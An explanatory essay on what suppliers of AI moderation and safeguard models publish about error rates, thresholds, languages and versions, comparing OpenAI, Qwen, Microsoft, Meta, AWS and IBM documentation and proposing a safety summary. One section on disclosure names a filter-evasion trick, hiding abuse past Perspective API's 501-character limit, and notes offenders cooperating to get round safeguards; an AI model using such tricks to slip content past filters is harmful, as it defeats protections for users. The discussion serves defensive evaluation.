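Sexual content has the highest AUPRC of the 13 categories and threatening harassment the lowest, but the model isn't necessarily worse at recognising threats. Random scores would give an AUPRC about equal to the share of test items that contain that harm, so rarer harms tend to get lower values, and OpenAI doesn't give those shares.

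For the same reason, the debt-advice company can't expect an AUPRC of 0.826 for self-harm intent on its own traffic, where serious messages are rare. It also can't work out how many suicidal users the model would catch at a threshold of 0.5, because AUPRC combines the results for every threshold. The sheet contains no error rates at any threshold, no calibration results and no contact for reporting a miss.

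OpenAI ran these tests when it released the model in September 2024, and notes that they leave out newer datasets. The test material included tweets, Reddit comments and posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, which have little in common with questions about a creditor's letter. OpenAI also mentions using Perspective API as a baseline, but the sheet doesn't include Perspective's results, so a forum that is losing Perspective this month can't use the sheet to tell which model did better.

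### Other suppliers' documents

The table compares this sheet with OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, and a November 2024 version of Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on Azure AI Content Safety.

| | omni-moderation | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard | Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm definitions | 13, some with borderline cases | The customer writes them | 9, plus three severity levels | 4, plus four severity levels |
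| Harms not covered | No list | Depends on the customer's policy | No list | No list |
| Error rates at a stated threshold | None | Accuracy and F1; the model has no threshold | F1 in two modes; precision and recall on four tests | None |
| Calibration | None | The model gives no score | The usual output has no score | None |
| Languages | Better accuracy in forty, without figures | 14, tested only as a chatbot | 119 supported; results for 40 on users' messages and 17 on answers | 8 |
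| Test data | Mostly named public datasets | One internal and two public datasets | Mostly named public datasets | None described |
| Version history | A date in the model's name | Names the model it came from | First release | None |
| Notice of changes | None in the sheet | A downloaded copy doesn't change | A downloaded copy doesn't change | None |
| Contact for reporting misses | None | None | A link to the public code page | None, but Microsoft has a separate guide to wrong results |

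The gpt-oss-safeguard report has ten tables of results, and eight of them cover the model's performance as a chatbot, a use that OpenAI advises against. OpenAI ran these tests because anyone can download the model and use it that way. One table has the larger model's name above two columns, so readers have to guess that the second column is for the smaller model.

Microsoft publishes no error rates in its note because performance depends on each customer's use and data, but it explains how customers can measure their own. It suggests starting with about 50 examples for each category. That is a reasonable start, though a model that caught all 50 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 6%. Microsoft also defines hate as language that demeans people for attributes such as race, religion or ability, but gives "you are an idiot" as an example. A forum owner can't tell from this whether ordinary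 insults belong in the category.

Safeguard models often accept text in far more languages than their suppliers have tested. In its guidance on Azure's text filters, Microsoft names eight languages used for training and testing, and warns that quality may vary in others. On its catalogue page, *Azure AI Content Safety*, it advertises support for more than 100.

On one test of users' messages, the Qwen team reported that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 score for English of 92.1 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode. Across 30 less prominent languages, the average was 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode. A company that chose loose mode after testing it in English could get much worse results for clients who write in other languages.

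Meta documents error rates better. Its notes on Llama Guard 4 give both recall and the false-positive rate, so a company can roughly estimate its misses and false alarms, which it can't do from an AUPRC or F1 score alone. By contrast, AWS advertises that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. That figure is a best case, and it doesn't account for harmless content blocked by mistake, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

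IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* classifies content scoring from 0 to 0.3 as safe, from 0.4 to 0.7 as needing review, and from 0.8 to 1 as needing to be flagged or restricted. The message about three missed payments, which scored 0.35 in the opening example, would fall between the first two bands. The bands also mean little without error rates, and a small Granite Guardian model raised a great many false alarms in Lek and colleagues' test.

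### What researchers find missing from model cards

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, 376 had safety-specific fields and 106 had an acceptable use policy, which sets out forbidden uses. The researchers object that safety sections often contain only general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without explaining what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed.

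The researchers found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256 cards and terms related to information security in 288, but these counts probably overstate how many cards discuss those topics. Both lists of search terms include "capabilities", so a card that merely praised a model's coding capabilities would count towards both totals.

Chae and colleagues also found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model card contained, while the developer's identity explained much more. This suggests that customers don't favor better-documented models, so suppliers have little commercial reason to improve their documentation.

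The researchers also want developers to disclose which other models influenced a model, for instance by labelling its training data. This is useful for safeguard models too. The Qwen team reports that several Qwen models labelled training data for Qwen3Guard by voting, and that their combined labels had an F1 score above 0.9 against human labels. A company that already rents a Qwen chat model should know this, because the chat model and Qwen3Guard might miss the same hint.

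Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card with entries for known failures, untested uses, the next review date and a contact for safety concerns. The card would need changes to suit safeguard models. For example, it covers whether a model refuses to explain suicide methods, but the debt-advice company needs to know whether a model recognises a suicidal user. Numerical test results are also optional. The researchers exclude closed, hosted models because their providers can enforce rules on use. That is a fair reason if the concern is misuse, but customers of a hosted safeguard model can't inspect it and may not know when it changes, so they especially need the card.

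Even when the information exists, it can be hard to find. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) studied 100 Hugging Face model cards and documents for five leading AI models. It counted 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% mentioned safety tests and about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, often in very little detail. It also found that developers often leave documents unchanged when they update the model.

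*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. None explained how the developer would keep checking accuracy after release, or how somebody could challenge harmful behaviour. Only one directly gave a contact for the developers. The sample was small and included no safeguard models, but the researchers had picked half of the cards from examples that earlier studies praised.

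### A list for the debt-advice company

The table below lists what the company needs from its supplier and the failure each item could help prevent. The last column applies to a company that uses OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

| What the supplier should publish | Failure it could prevent | What OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions with borderline examples | The company assumes that a category for suicidal intent covers hints | Definitions, with a few examples |
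| Harms the model was not built to catch | Nobody adds a check for loan sharks | No list |
| Recall and false-positive rate for each harm at stated thresholds | The company sets a threshold that misses most hints | AUPRC only |
| The meaning of a score, and the cut-off for a flag | Staff read 0.35 as a 35% chance of danger | Calls the score the model's confidence, but gives no cut-offs |
| Results for each language tested | The filter misses a suicidal client who writes in Polish | Reports an improvement in forty languages, without figures |
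| The source and date of the test data | The company relies on results from old tweets | Names most of the datasets and gives the date |
| A version number and a list of changes | Nobody can tell why scores moved | A dated version, but no list of changes in the sheet |
| Notice before a change | The threshold stops suiting the model | Normally six months before retirement, and an email if an update materially reduces the service |
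| A contact for reporting misses | The same miss happens at other companies | None in the sheet |

The list of harms a model does *not* cover may be the easiest item to write and the one suppliers most often leave out. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2025) claims comprehensive coverage and names risks such as social bias, profanity, violence and hallucination (made-up or unsupported answers). A debt adviser reading that list would have to notice that it doesn't mention people under threat from a lender. She would be much less likely to overlook a sentence stating that the model looks for harmful writing and may miss people who need help.

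Notice of changes matters most for hosted services. According to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, AWS periodically updates the models behind its guardrails, and the updates apply automatically. AWS advises customers to keep testing, which is easier if they know the date of each update.

A useful notice would also give results for the old and new versions on the same tests. The Qwen team produced such a comparison when it tested two of Meta's models against its own. Llama Guard 4 had a lower average F1 score than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on both users' messages and AI answers in the English, Chinese and multilingual tests. The largest drop was on multilingual answers, from 65.8 to 53.4. Qwen had an interest in making Meta's models look weak, but a customer about to upgrade would want to see these figures and hear Meta's explanation.

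A contact for reporting misses would help because the developer can see patterns that no single customer can. If illegal lenders start using a new word for their loans, the debt-advice company may discover one miss and assume it is a one-off. A developer that receives the same report from 50 companies knows that the model needs more training. Before reporting a miss, the debt-advice company would have to remove names and account details, and it might need the client's permission to send the message. Microsoft publishes a guide to handling false alarms and misses in Azure AI Content Safety, which gives customers a starting point.

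### What only the developer can know

Only the developer knows how it trained the model, what instructions it gave the people who labelled the data, and which weaknesses it found in private tests. If it also hosts the model, it knows when the next version will arrive. Testing would reveal these things to the debt-advice company only slowly and at great expense, if at all.

The company has to measure other things itself, such as how often its users are in danger, how many flags its staff can read, and whether its software handles a failed check properly. A developer can't choose the company's threshold, because the right threshold depends on all three.

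Developers and deployers share responsibility for measuring error rates. Measuring recall on rare cases takes a small company a lot of staff time, because people have to read many messages to find each case. A developer can build one good set of test messages and publish the results for every customer. The company can more easily measure its own false-positive rate, because it has plenty of harmless messages, and that rate depends heavily on what its users write about. It would therefore make sense for developers to concentrate on publishing recall for difficult cases, while deployers measure their own false-positive rates.

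The developer should report test results for narrower groups of messages than its categories. A recall of 90% for "self-harm" could combine 99% for direct statements with 40% for hints, if most of the test messages were direct. The company needs both figures, along with a few sample messages so that it can judge whether they resemble the ones its clients send. It should still test the model on whatever serious messages it has, since its clients may express despair differently from the people who wrote the developer's test.

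### Would more detail help people evade the filter?

Some people who want to get past a filter would certainly read its documentation. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) offenders work together to get around safeguards, and that developers typically describe their safety mechanisms only in general terms. Developers also can't publish a test set of CSAM, because possessing it is illegal in most countries.

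The risk that disclosure will help people evade a model is a good reason to withhold certain details, but a weak reason to withhold error rates. A fraudster who learns that a model catches 60% of loan scams still doesn't know how to write one that it will miss. He can find that out anyway by sending drafts to a free endpoint or testing an open-weight model in private. The debt-advice company mostly needs the model to detect people who aren't trying to evade it.

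Publishing a specific trick is much more dangerous. Anyone who knew about Perspective API's 501-character limit, for example, could have hidden abuse at the end of a long post. But because Jigsaw didn't document the limit, forum owners didn't know to split long posts before checking them. A supplier could tell its customers about such a limit privately, give them time to adapt and publish it later, as software companies often do with security flaws.

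Developers could use three levels of disclosure:

- Anyone can read the definitions, error rates, languages tested and version history.
- Customers who agree to confidentiality can also see recent failures and sample misses.
- Only organisations with legal authority handle illegal test material, and the developer publishes the resulting error rates without the material itself.

The supplier of a free service with thousands of customers, some of whom may be fraudsters, would find the middle level hard to run. It might ask for proof of a registered business, which the debt-advice company could provide in a few minutes but a volunteer-run forum could not. Essential warnings therefore belong at the public level, including warnings about any whole type of harm that the model doesn't detect.

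*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) proposes giving security its own section in model cards. A developer of safeguard models could use that section to say whether it had tested common ways of disguising harmful text, without revealing which ones got past the model.

### Who would write it, and who would read it?

Documentation takes time, and a developer that gives a model away earns nothing directly from that work. In a review of earlier research, Appel identifies effort as an important reason developers seldom use the existing standards. If documentation requirements were strict, a volunteer might decide not to release a useful classifier at all.

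Large developers could provide much of the missing information with very little work, however. OpenAI must have calculated precision and recall at many thresholds to obtain its AUPRC values. It could calculate recall and the false-positive rate at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 from the same test results without running the model again. New tests would take more work, but not a great deal. If writing a message that hints at suicide takes five minutes and two clinicians each spend a minute labelling it, 300 messages take 35 hours, or about one person's working week, and the results could help every customer.

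A volunteer shouldn't have to do even that, but can still note what wasn't tested. "Not tested on hints of suicide" takes a few seconds to write and would warn the debt-advice company not to rely on the model to detect them. Poor documentation of a safeguard model is probably not better than none, although Appel argues that it is. A company that reads an unsupported claim of 95% recall may stop looking for misses, whereas if it found no figure it would know it had to test.

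A busy company may not read the documentation. Chae and colleagues discuss research showing that compulsory notices, such as privacy policies, often fail to inform people. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers, but that doesn't solve the problem for a ten-person firm whose only programmer also looks after the website.

A short summary that software can read would help more. Mamirov and colleagues recommend publishing documentation in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, as well as in ordinary documents. A summary for an invented safeguard model might look like this:

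```json
{
  "version": "2026-11-02",
  "replaces": "2026-03-15",
  "languages_tested": ["English", "Polish"],
  "not_tested": ["reports of illegal lenders"],
  "threshold": 0.5,
  "false_positive_rate": 0.01,
  "recall": {
    "direct statement of suicidal intent": 0.94,
    "indirect hint of suicide": 0.58
  },
  "report_misses": "support form in the customer account"
}
```

The programmer could read this in a minute and see that the model would miss about 42 of every 100 hints like those in the test. She could lower the threshold or add a second check. She could also write a short program that reads the file every morning and emails her when the version changes.

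Other organisations could read the summaries for small companies. A maker of forum software could warn its customers when a filter hasn't been tested in their language, and a group such as ROOST could compare models. Checking whether documentation is complete is already cheap. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to find and score the public documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Their method checks only whether a developer has published something on each subject, so someone would still have to test whether the figures are accurate.

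### Would published error rates apply to another company?

Microsoft is right that no single accuracy figure applies to every customer. In the Qwen team's tests on English user messages, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 98.0 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous requests, but only 51.3 on ToxicChat, which contains real chatbot queries. A supplier that published only the first result would badly mislead customers about the model's performance.

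Developers should publish results from several tests and describe each test, so that customers can look for the one closest to their own service. Shared definitions would make the results easier to compare. In its notes on *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta says it based the model's categories on a list from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests, partly to encourage a common standard. But Meta compared the model with its predecessor on an internal test, which customers can't repeat.

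Bad results are also more likely than good ones to hold for a company's own messages. If a model misses 40% of direct statements of suicidal intent in its developer's own test, it is unlikely to recognise hints from the debt-advice company's clients when they write about their debts. Even if the model catches 99%, the company still has to test it on its clients' messages. The company can use published figures to reject poor models and save its small collection of real cases for choosing between the rest.
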